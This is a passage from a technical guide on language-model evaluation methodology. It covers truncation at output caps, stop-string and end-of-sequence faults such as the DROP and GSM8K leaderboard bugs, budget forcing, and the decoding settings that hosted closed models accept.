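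Excluding truncated responses gives a_finished, the accuracy of the responses that finished within the limit. If truncated responses would otherwise score zero, excluding them raises accuracy by (1 − F(c)) · a_finished, which is at most the truncation rate.

Excluding answers cut off by the output limit would be a poor choice for a test of how accuracy changes as problems get longer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports tests of this kind on language models, with tasks that included adding binary numbers. Longer sums need more working, so exclusion would tend to remove the hardest cases.

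Excluding truncated responses can also leave each model with a different set of questions. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in generated text, capped responses at 7,168 tokens and dropped every truncated one. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 12% to 13% of its responses, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost none. Keeping only the questions that every model finished would give every model the same set, but it would leave mostly questions with short answers.

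*CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's scores on public benchmark questions and on fresh versions of them, to check whether the public score is inflated. In the first run, OLMo-2-7B reached the output limit on 25.3% of the questions. Excluding questions where the answer to any version was truncated changed the estimated gap between the model's public and fresh scores from +0.015 to −0.008. A rerun with a higher limit reduced truncation to 0.2%.

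*CleanScore* accepts a rerun as adequate if at most 1% of responses are still truncated. SmolLM2-1.7B's truncation rate fell from 14.5% to 2.0%, still above that threshold.

With sampling, rerunning only the truncated questions introduces a new bias. Suppose a model gets stuck at random on 20% of its responses and is right on all the others. Its pass@1 is 80% at any cap that fits a normal response. If the evaluator reruns the stuck responses, 80% of them succeed on the second attempt and the score rises to 96%. To avoid this, the evaluator can rerun every question or have the model continue from where it was cut off.

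**Forcing an answer.** The evaluator adds a phrase such as "The final answer is" to the unfinished text and lets the model write a few more tokens. Every question then has an answer, but the score depends on the added phrase and on where the output was cut off.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested open reasoning models on AIME and MATH-500 without their full working. Erasing all the working lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 points. When the models kept only the first part, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. Forcing an answer may therefore do more to recover answers the model has already written than to complete its reasoning.

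On a multiple-choice test, some forced answers will also be correct by chance. If the questions in the example above had four options and the model guessed at random whenever it reached the output limit, its score would rise from 50.8% to 58.9%.

The best of these options is usually to raise the cap for every question until very few responses reach it. Counting those few as wrong then has little effect on the score.

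### Choosing a cap

Verma recommends using held-out questions, which are not part of the final test, to choose the maximum output length. The evaluator raises the limit until almost no outputs are truncated and the score stays within a chosen tolerance of its plateau, then confirms the setting on a second held-out set. The evaluator needs to repeat this check for each new model, prompt, task or reasoning mode.

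If the finished responses stay the same, a higher cap can improve only the truncated ones, so by the score formula the score cannot rise by more than the truncation rate. A low truncation rate therefore means the score is near its plateau. In Verma's sweep, 3.0% of responses were truncated at 512 tokens, and doubling the cap added 1.14 points. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were truncated, so a higher cap could have added at most 0.2 points.

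A small held-out set can miss rare long responses. If the true truncation rate is 1%, a sample of 300 independent responses has about a 5% chance of containing no truncated responses, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance. The held-out questions should also be as hard as the test questions. A cap of 8,192 tokens would have cut off 15% of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH500, but three-quarters of its responses on AIME.

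In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a quicker method to set the cap for each pair of model and benchmark. They first ran the model with a generous cap, such as 32,000 tokens, then set the final cap to a round number near the longest output. This works well when every response ends naturally. If even one response loops until it reaches the generous cap, the longest output no longer indicates how many tokens the other responses need.

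A low cap matters less for some purposes, such as sorting problems by difficulty. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied how reliably evaluators can do this. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the sets of problems selected at the two caps overlapped by 90%. The sets from two runs at the same cap overlapped by 88%, so changing the cap affected the selection no more than repeating the run did.

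### Auditing truncation after a run

The most direct way to check whether responses were cut off is to count the finish reasons, because software can extract an answer from an unfinished response. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how well models find problems with a similar structure, used a language model as a judge. The judge reached its output cap in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but the software still extracted verdicts from them. The researchers discarded those results.

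Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, checked whether truncation was likely to change their results. For each of nine models on four kinds of task, they multiplied the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished responses. They flagged any product of 0.04 or more, and 35 of the 36 combinations fell below that threshold.

| Model | Truncation rate | Pass-rate gap | Product |
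|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 0.32 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.9% | 0.44 | 0.101 |

R1-Distill-Llama-8B had more truncated responses than Qwen3-8B but a smaller product, because its truncated and finished responses passed at similar rates.

Rearranging the score formula shows what the product measures:

a_finished − S(c) = (1 − F(c)) · (a_finished − a_truncated)

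The product is how much the score would change if the evaluator excluded truncated responses. In a pilot test for *Retrieved but not ranked*, accuracy in one condition was 63.6% overall and 82.9% on complete responses, so the product was 0.193, nearly five times the threshold.

Wang and colleagues describe the product of the truncation rate and the accuracy gap between finished and truncated responses as a worst-case estimate of the effect of truncation. This holds only if the truncated responses would have been no more accurate than the finished ones under a higher limit. That assumption is often reasonable, since harder questions tend to be the ones with truncated responses, but when it fails, the product can understate the effect. Suppose 30% of responses are truncated, and half of the truncated responses and half of the finished ones are correct. The product is zero, but if a higher limit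 would raise the truncated group's accuracy to 80%, the score is 9 points too low. Evaluators should therefore report the truncation rate as well as the product.

A single truncation rate for the whole experiment can also hide a bias in the comparison. In the same pilot, the cap truncated 49.6% of all answers, but the rate was 50% to 53% with extra context and 38.6% without it. The researchers discarded the pilot. They now check finish reasons after every run and report truncation separately for each condition.

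The same check helps when comparing a model before and after training. In *GlyphBench*, training reduced the share of truncated responses on a set of reasoning problems from 22.55% to 6.54% at a cap of 32,000 tokens, and the average response became about a third shorter. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from more responses finishing within the cap.

### Responses that never end

Raising the cap does not help a response that is stuck in a loop. If some responses loop forever, the truncation rate cannot fall below their share of the total, and the average length keeps growing with the cap. If 5% of responses loop, raising the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens makes those responses add about 1,640 more tokens per question on average, without adding any right answers. The score may still level off, but an evaluator who waits for truncation to reach zero will never find a suitable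 cap.

One combination failed Wang and colleagues' audit because Qwen3-30B-A3B produced endless strings of accent marks in response to some harmful requests. They classed this as a failure of the model rather than a sign that the cap was too low. Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's truncated responses in *LatentMD* also repeated a single character until they reached the limit.

Rerunning the truncated questions with a higher cap helps to distinguish responses stuck in a loop from those that are just long. During the work for *Retrieved but not ranked*, successive increases in the cap reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, so many of the responses had only needed a higher cap. If truncation hardly falls, the evaluator can search the responses for long repeated passages to check for loops.

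A response stuck in a loop should normally count as wrong, because the model failed to answer at the tested settings and a higher cap would not have helped. Excluding it would hide a failure that users could also encounter. But if the loops appear only with greedy decoding, the remedy is to change the decoding method and rerun the whole test.

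## How stop strings and end-of-sequence tokens change scores

If a stop string appears before the answer, generation ends too early, even when the response is well below the output cap. If the model never produces its end-of-sequence token, or the engine doesn't recognise it, the response runs on into unrelated text. These faults can lower one model's score by more than 80 points without changing another's.

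### Why evaluators add stop strings

GSM8K set-ups for base models use the stop string "Question:" because the model may invent another question after solving Natalia's problem. If generation continued, an extractor that takes the last number would return one from the invented problem instead of the correct answer, 72.

In code benchmarks, too, a model can keep writing after it has completed the answer. A HumanEval prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a description, and the model writes the body. Without stop strings, it would go on to write more functions or statements. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, used five stop strings, each a line break followed by "class", "def", "#", "if" or "print". The body of a Python function is indented, so any of these at the start of a line normally means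 that the function is over.

Stop strings such as a line break followed by "def" are designed for responses that start inside the function. A chat model may instead write an introductory sentence and then the whole function, beginning with its "def" line. The stop string would then end the response before any code appeared.

Other programming languages need different stopping rules. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, a 2022 study, cut the output after the closing brace in seven languages, including JavaScript and Rust, and used the keyword "end" for Ruby. In Java and C#, the function sits inside a class that needs its own closing brace. A model left to write that brace could start another function and reach the 256-token cap before finishing it. An extra function seldom fails a test if it is complete, but an unfinished one can stop the program from compiling. The researchers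 therefore cut the output after the first function and added the class's closing brace themselves.

Chat models rarely need stop strings, because they normally end each reply with an end-of-sequence token. Many use one token for the end of a reply and another for the end of a document. The inference engine needs a list of the tokens that should stop generation, and it usually reads this list from configuration files supplied with the model.

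### A full stop on the DROP benchmark

DROP is a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on the facts in a paragraph. Hugging Face added it to its leaderboard of open models in autumn 2023. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other benchmarks. Hugging Face investigated, and its post *Open LLM Leaderboard* traces much of the problem to the use of a full stop as the stop string.

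Because the stop string was a full stop, it also ended answers at the decimal point. A model that began to write 12.25 stopped at 12, and the investigators found no model that had correctly answered a question with a decimal answer.

The same stop string let generation run too long when the answer was a whole number. Whole numbers contain no full stop, so the model kept writing after the answer. Better models imitated the worked examples and began a new passage, and generation ended only at the first full stop in that passage. In the published example, the correct answer is 10, and the model wrote "10", a blank line and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360".

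DROP gives partial credit with an F1 score, which measures how many words the output shares with the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

The scorer reduced the output to seven words: "10", "passage", "2011.0", "census", "recorded", "population" and "1001360.0". The reference had become "10.0", which matched none of them, so a correct answer scored 0.

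The mismatch between "10" and "10.0" came from a separate fault in the scorer. The scorer converts numbers to a standard form, but it did not treat a line break as the end of a word, so it processed "10", the blank line and "Passage" as one word and left the number unconverted. If it had converted the number, one word would have matched, and the plain formula would have given an F1 of 2 × 1/(7 + 1) = 0.25. *DROP* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also sets F1 to 0 when the numbers in the output and the reference do not match.

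| F1 for the published example | Original number handling | Number recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Output ends at the full stop | 0 | 0.25 |
| Output ends at the first line break | 1 | 1 |

Ending the output at the line break fixes this example without changing the scorer, because nothing then follows the number. If only the number handling were corrected, the answer would still lose three-quarters of the credit.

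The fault lowered the scores of models that followed the format of the examples well and then wrote long continuations. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B scored lower than expected from their other results, while Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B scored about as expected. A user commenting on clefourrier's (2023) launch announcement, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, had found the same pattern in Mistral 7B. The model gave the correct answer, 10, and then began a passage about a basketball team.

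Hugging Face tested a fix by cutting each stored output at its first line break and rescoring it. The new scores tracked the models' results on other benchmarks much more closely, but cutting could not restore digits missing from answers such as 12.25. Hugging Face argued that the fault gave no model an unfair advantage because it affected all of them. However, a model that would have answered more of the decimal questions correctly lost more points.

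A full correction required generating new responses. In 10% of cases, the output matched the start of a decimal answer and broke off at the decimal point. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that might also have been incomplete, which brought the total to 46%. The number-handling fault pushed the estimate above half. clefourrier had announced that the whole autumn update took a year of GPU time for more than 2,000 models, but Hugging Face later put it at eight years, much of it spent on DROP.

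The harness had followed the official DROP code closely, so fixing the problem properly meant writing a new version of the evaluation. About three weeks after adding DROP to the leaderboard, Hugging Face removed it until someone had written that version.

### A colon on GSM8K

The leaderboard's GSM8K task also used a colon as a stop string. *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, gives an example that asks for the average of typing speeds of 47, 52 and 57 words per minute. The full solution reaches the correct answer, 52, but the leaderboard cut it off after "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:" and marked it wrong.

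ArkaAbacus measured the effect on two related models in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*. Removing the colon from the stop list raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8% to 90.9%, and that of Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a version with further training, from 67.8% to 88.9%. The gap between them shrank from 18.0 points to 2.0. The Smaug figures come from internal tests by its developer, Abacus.AI, which had an interest in the correction, but the mechanism is easy to check in the stored outputs.

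The leaderboard's maintainers already knew about the colon. They had kept the same version of the harness for a year so that every model had the same set-up, and rerunning more than 6,000 models was not possible. They argued that the set-up helped models on some tasks and hurt them on others, so the overall ranking should be fair. That would require the gains and losses to balance for each model. The colon lowered Llama's score by 5 points and Smaug's by 21, and there is no evidence that Smaug gained 16 more points than Llama elsewhere.

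The colon fault may also explain some older results. *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard* reports leaderboard scores between 2 and 12 for a family of mathematics models. The developer had published scores of 64 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 81 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some of the failed answers were unfinished, which is consistent with the colon fault but could also result from a low output cap.

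### A line break inside the reasoning

Stopping at a line break was the right fix for DROP, but it can ruin a reasoning model's score. RedSage-Bench is a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, and its released code stops generation at the first line break. This works for a model that replies with a single letter. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran this code on ten models, including the reasoning model Qwen3.6-35B, in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. Qwen wrote a line break early in its reasoning, so every response ended before giving an answer.

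Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% with the stop string and 85.9% without it. The gain was between 81.4 and 90.1 points on each of the benchmark's five tasks. The stop string alone was enough to cause the zero, but removing it may not explain the whole gain, because Berriche and colleagues also raised the output cap so that the reasoning could finish, and removed the reasoning from the text before extracting the answer.

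None of the other nine models had this problem on RedSage-Bench. An evaluator who tested the stop string on a few ordinary models would have found nothing wrong. The 0% score was a warning, since random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score higher.

A stop string can also fail to work. In task files for the LM Evaluation Harness, `\n` means a line break inside double quotes, but a backslash followed by the letter n inside single quotes. An evaluator who uses the wrong quotation marks gets a stop string that models almost never write, and the harness accepts it without a warning.

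### When a response runs past its answer

A small mistake in training can leave a model unable to end its responses properly, and the resulting drop in its score can look like damage to its reasoning. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) trained a base model on another 200 billion tokens. The model improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27% to 25.14%.

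The model's answers ran too long because it never learned to produce the end-of-sequence token. Training normally corrects a model when it predicts the next token badly, but the training code skipped this correction for end-of-sequence tokens, even though the model saw them between documents. On BBH, the model often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. In about 60% of the overlong answers, the extra text began with the marker that opens a web page in the training data.

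Li and colleagues repeated the training with the correction restored and nothing else changed. They compared the three versions on 5,545 BBH questions that have a fixed set of possible answers.

| Measure | Before the extra training | After it | With the correction restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text begins with the reference answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Share of those that the scorer accepted | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
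| Accuracy | 50.30% | 25.86% | 69.09% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third, so the rejected extra text accounts for the whole drop. The extra training raised the share of answers that began correctly by 19 points, but the reported accuracy halved. On all of BBH, the repaired model scored 66.44%.

The first row also gives evaluators a test that needs only the stored text, though wrong answers can pass it. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers "(A) and (B)" where the reference is "(A)", and the text still begins with the reference answer. Such cases must have been rare here, since the repaired model's accuracy almost equals its share of matching openings.

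The fault affected other benchmarks unevenly. HumanEval rose from 32.32% to 42.07% after the repair, while PIQA and HellaSwag moved by less than 0.2 points. Evaluators usually score those two by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which doesn't depend on a stopping rule.

Overlong answers can also reverse the apparent effect of a training method. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) tested a new way to fine-tune Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. On a set of Python tasks, exact-match accuracy in one run was 12.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.9% with the new method. After training with the new method, the model more often wrote the correct code and then kept going. When the researchers accepted any output that began with the correct code, the new method scored higher. The comparison is even because they applied this rule to both training methods,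 and they also applied it to a second model. However, a user who runs the code would still have to remove the extra text.

A missing configuration file may also prevent a sound model from getting a score. In *GSM8K failure with Llama 3 finetunes*, users of the same leaderboard report that some modified versions of Llama 3 received no GSM8K result. Several lacked the generation_config file, and one user's local test gave scores once he added it. The file can list the tokens that end a response. Llama 3's chat models use a separate token to end a reply, so the engine may not have recognized that token without the file. Other models without the file had worked normally, so its absence does not always cause a failure.

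### When a model ends too early, or cannot end

A model can produce its end-of-sequence token before answering. On CyberMetric, another cybersecurity benchmark, the prompt asks for a reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X is a placeholder for a letter. Berriche and colleagues found that one model, Foundation-Sec, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for comparable models. Removing the placeholder restored valid responses. Changing the output cap or the extractor would not have helped, because the responses were empty.

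Engines also have settings that prevent a response from ending normally, such as vLLM's ignore_eos, which continues generation past the end-of-sequence token. This is useful in speed tests, where every response should have the same length. If an evaluator leaves it on for GSM8K, the model may answer 72 and then write new problems until it reaches the output limit.

The min_tokens setting blocks the end-of-sequence token until the response reaches a minimum length. If the minimum is 50 tokens and the model answers Natalia's question in 12, it has to write at least 38 more. An extractor that takes the last number may then pick one from the extra text instead of the answer.

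### Finding the fault in the outputs

To tell these faults apart, an evaluator needs the finish reason, the raw text before extraction and, ideally, the token IDs. The IDs matter because engines usually leave special tokens out of the text. In vLLM, the stop_reason field distinguishes stop strings from ordinary end-of-sequence tokens and gives the ID of any extra stop token that ended the response.

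| Fault | Finish reason | Raw output |
|---|---|---|
| Stop string cuts off the answer | Stop string | Ends mid-solution, often with no final answer |
| Stop string appears in the reasoning | Stop string | Empty, or reasoning that never closes |
| Stop string never matches | Never the stop string | Contains the text that should have ended it |
| Engine misses the end-of-sequence token | Mostly the cap | The token's ID appears, followed by more text |
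| Model did not learn to end | Mostly the cap or a stop string | Correct answer, then unrelated text, with no end token |
| Model ends too early | End-of-sequence token | Empty or only a few tokens long |
| ignore_eos is on | Mostly the cap | End token followed by more text |
| min_tokens is too high | Often the end-of-sequence token | Many responses at or just above the minimum length |

An engine that fails to detect the end-of-sequence token leaves the same traces as one with `ignore_eos` turned on, so the evaluator has to check the request settings to tell which happened.

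Stop strings are meant to end responses, so finding that one did so is not by itself evidence of a fault. An evaluator can measure the share of those responses that have no extractable answer, then let these continue from where they stopped and count how many reach the correct answer. For the GSM8K fault, that means collecting every response that ended at a colon.

If a service uses the same code for a natural ending and a stop string, as in Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, the evaluator can rerun a sample of questions without stop strings and compare the texts.

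Removing extra text is much easier than recovering missing text, as the DROP case showed. Berriche and colleagues recommend storing raw outputs so that an evaluator can change the extraction or scoring rule without querying the model again. For a chat model, it is safest to let each response end by itself and make any further cuts to the stored copy. A base model still needs a stop string, because without one it would run to the cap on almost every question. A longer string, such as a line break followed by "Question:", is much less likely to appear in a solution than a colon.

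### Forcing a model to stop or continue

Some researchers deliberately override the model's own stopping point. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the token that marks the end of reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", which forces the model to answer. To lengthen the reasoning, they block that token and add the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to finish. After "Wait", it rereads the question and finds three.

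Forcing a model to stop can help measure its ability to solve a problem separately from its ability to finish. *ThinkBit* (2026) studied compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B, which store the model's weights with fewer bits. The table shows their greedy accuracy on MATH-500 when forced to answer after a set number of reasoning tokens, and when allowed to stop by themselves within about 32,000 tokens.

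| Version | Forced at 1,000 | Forced at 4,000 | Forced at 16,000 | Not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 74.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| *ThinkBit*'s Rec-h2 (0.52 GB) | 40.6% | 43.4% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| Q2_K (0.78 GB) | 41.4% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 27.8% |

Rec-h2 leads Q2_K by 11.2 points when both stop on their own, but the two are level when the researchers force an answer. So Rec-h2 finishes more often but doesn't solve more problems. The unforced score is the better guide for people who will run the model normally, because they can't use an unfinished response. The forced scores show that a better stopping rule would recover most of Q2_K's loss.

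A model's probability of ending its reasoning is a poor indicator of whether it has settled on the right answer. *Settle* (2026) compared pairs of partial solutions of equal length, where one had reached a correct answer that never changed afterwards and the other had not. Before the model was trained on when its answers stopped changing, this probability identified the settled solution in 50.7% of pairs, about the same as chance. After that training, the figure was above 80%.

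Forced answers also complicate comparisons of token use, because the answer adds tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) limited reasoning on AIME to 4,096 tokens, but the average total with the answer was about 4,180, so it used that same total for ordinary decoding in its comparison. The inserted text can also differ by task. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used "Final Answer:" for mathematics and science but opened a code block for programming questions.

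Forcing a model to continue by blocking its end token has had mixed results. With this method, the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500. The AIME gain is two problems out of 30, and it levelled off after six forced continuations. Blocking the end token too often sent the model into loops.

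*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested the method on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell at each step as average reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the method made almost no difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and did some harm to a 70-billion-parameter one. One likely reason s1-32B benefited more is that it stopped sooner. It used about 7,300 reasoning tokens at its best AIME score, so it had more to gain from checking its work. A model that has already reasoned for 17,000 tokens may have little left to check, and each "Wait" gives it another chance to change a correct answer.

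Whether a model benefits from continuing to reason matters more than which word prompts it to continue. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a token trained to extend reasoning. The trained token raised accuracy further where "Wait" had already helped, but made no significant difference elsewhere.

Laboratories can also use the term "budget forcing" for different procedures. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes one version that adds "Wait" a chosen number of times and another that keeps adding it until the reasoning reaches an exact length. *The Markovian Thinker* allowed up to 20 continuations within a fixed total.

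Forcing a model to continue when it would otherwise stop can determine which of two models scores higher. Without forcing, s1-32B and an early version of QwQ-32B both scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. The published 6.7-point lead of s1-32B comes entirely from forced continuation, which only that model received.

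## Closed models and hosted services that do not accept fixed settings

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can set the temperature, seed and output limit, then check that the engine used them. Companies that serve closed models decide which settings to accept, and some of the newest models accept very few.

### Temperature and seeds

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured the longest sequence of identical items that each of 205 models could count. They wanted to use greedy decoding for every model, but 33 (16%) offered no control over temperature.

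| Company | Models without temperature control | Reject the setting | Accept it but ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a model ignores the decoding settings instead of rejecting the request, it returns normal answers with no error, so the evaluator can unknowingly report greedy decoding that never took place.

The same model can reject fixed sampling settings or ignore them, depending on the service used to access it. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. But OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores these settings for the same model. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5. A harness that requests temperature 0 for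 either model through OpenRouter will therefore finish without an error, even though the setting has no effect.

An evaluator can test whether a service ignores the temperature setting by sending an open-ended request, such as "Name a town", 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at the default. If the answers vary just as much at 0, the setting probably has no effect. A little variation at 0 is normal, because server load changes the rounding in the model's calculations.

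Anthropic removed the temperature and top-p controls in stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either setting but not both, according to Anthropic, and Opus 4.7 accepts neither.

Some OpenAI models may accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. Dai and Fan describe the whole GPT-5 family as rejecting temperature. However, a user-compiled table on OpenAI's forum, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows GPT-5.2 accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", the default. The count of 27 therefore seems right with reasoning on, but some of those models may allow greedy decoding with it off.

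Dai and Fan count a further 25 models that do not accept a seed. Without one, an evaluator cannot request the same sampled response again. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) notes that some providers do not preserve a seed's effect when they change their infrastructure, so a seed that works today may later stop working.

### Locked models are not always less stable

Dai and Fan checked how much the lack of control mattered by repeating their test five times on ten models. Each run measured the model's counting capacity, the sequence length up to which it usually gives the exact count. These are five of the ten models.

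| Model | Temperature | Capacity in five runs | Standard deviation, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Rejected | 101, 102, 103, 103, 101 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Ignored | 348, 358, 370, 351, 351 | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ignored | 162, 162, 159, 179, 161 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Rejected | 106, 106, 96, 114, 108 | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Set to 0 | 370, 424, 407, 370, 370 | 7.2% |

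Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the ten models with its temperature set to 0, and its results varied the most. Its five runs were all correct or all incorrect at 83% of the lengths they shared, compared with about 87% expected from independent draws.

One model is too few to show that temperature 0 makes hosted models less stable. Each capacity is also based on many replies, which averages out much of the randomness in any single reply. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a hosted model's score at temperature 0 as exact. Anthropic says that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

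### Effort levels instead of token budgets

Reasoning models usually offer a choice of effort level, which influences how much they reason but does not fix the number of tokens. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", but not every model supports all of them, and the default varies between models. A user complains about this in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, noting that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature by default and GPT-5 does not. Two OpenAI models tested at default settings may therefore differ in whether they reason at all.

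Some Anthropic models no longer accept a fixed thinking budget. A request that sets one for Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, evaluators can turn thinking off for Claude Opus 5 only at effort levels up to "high", so they cannot test the two highest levels with and without thinking. With thinking off, the model sometimes writes tool calls as plain text or includes internal tags in its answer, and either could cause errors in answer extraction.

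A hosted service can also ignore an effort setting without reporting an error. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning.effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. If an evaluator used only that setting to compare "low" with "high" before then, both runs had the same effort level.

Potatmitis and colleagues ran three reasoning models ten times at each level of reasoning effort. Higher effort used more tokens, but the differences in score were no larger than the variation between runs. With only one run at each level, higher effort could easily have appeared to improve scores.

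### What an output limit counts

An output limit may cover only the text the evaluator receives, or the model's hidden reasoning as well. For Claude models, Anthropic counts both towards max_tokens. This matters when upgrading, because Claude Opus 5 thinks by default and Opus 4.8 did not. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, Opus 4.8 could use all of them for its answer, but if Opus 5 uses 3,500 for thinking, it has 596 left for its answer.

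OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept max_tokens. They use max_completion_tokens, which also counts reasoning tokens. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* describes it as a budget that covers more than the text received.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks such as reordering a list by swapping neighbouring items, and estimated the number of steps at which each model's accuracy fell to 50%. The paper states that its cap of 8,192 tokens applied to visible output and did not count the hidden reasoning of models such as o3.

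That gave the models unequal token budgets. GPT-4o had to fit all its working into 8,192 tokens, while o3-mini could reason first and then use all 8,192 for its written solution. GPT-4o reached 22 steps and o3-mini 31. Guo and colleagues suggest that reasoning extended o3-mini's range, which is plausible, but the result doesn't show how o3-mini would do with the same total number of tokens as GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the cap may have lowered scores on the longest problems, and they did not record truncation rates for the whole experiment.

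The description also conflicts with how OpenAI's settings work. If Guo and colleagues sent the cap as max_completion_tokens, o3's hidden reasoning would have counted towards it and could have used it up. They also list temperature 0 for all twelve models, including o3 and o3-mini, which reject that setting. Another laboratory would need the original requests to know which settings were used for these models.

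### LexiCon's listed settings

LexiCon is a planning benchmark in which a model must find the shortest plan that obeys constraints, such as keeping a certain door locked. In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) gave each model the highest output limit its developer allowed, which covered both reasoning and the final answer.

| Output limit | Models listed at temperature 0.2 | Models listed at temperature 1 |
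|---|---|---|
| 128K | GPT-5 | – |
| 100K | – | o3 |
| 64K | Gemini 2.5 Pro; Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking |
| 40K | DeepSeek R1 | – |
| 32K | GPT-4.1 | – |
| 8K | DeepSeek V3; Gemini 2.0 Pro | – |

Setting every model's output limit to "the maximum allowed" gave GPT-5 more than three times as many tokens as DeepSeek R1. R1 could have failed some long problems because of its lower limit, and only the finish reasons would show how often that happened.

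Mantenoglou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2, except for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, which allowed only 1. Their table lists 0.2 for GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models listed temperature as unsupported in August 2025. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried 0.1 with the smaller GPT-5 nano and got an error because the model accepts only 1.

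According to the same thread, gpt-5-chat-latest, a version without adjustable reasoning, does accept a temperature. But Mantenoglou and colleagues describe GPT-5 as one of their reasoning models, so they probably used the standard version. Most likely, the 0.2 in the table is a mistake, or their software removed the setting before sending the request. Either way, GPT-5 would have run at its fixed temperature of 1, the same as o3.

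### Comparing a greedy open model with a sampled closed one

When a closed model allows only sampling, an evaluator may still use greedy decoding for an open model in the same comparison. The difference between the two scores then reflects the decoding methods as well as the models.

In the 2024 tests by Song and colleagues, Qwen2-7B scored 83.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 72.0% with unrestricted sampling. If a closed model that only allows sampling had a pass@1 of 78%, Qwen2-7B would lead it by 5.5 points with greedy decoding and trail it by 6 points with sampling. Repeating the closed model's run would make its 78% more precise, but would not remove the 11.5-point gap between Qwen2-7B's two scores.

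The bias can also favour the closed model. Many open reasoning models get stuck in loops with greedy decoding, so a comparison at "temperature 0 where supported" can lower their scores and leave the closed model's unchanged. Sampling from both models removes this problem, although the closed model's provider may still apply an undisclosed top-p or top-k.

Running the closed model only once also adds random error. On GPQA, the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 3.5 points for a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly.

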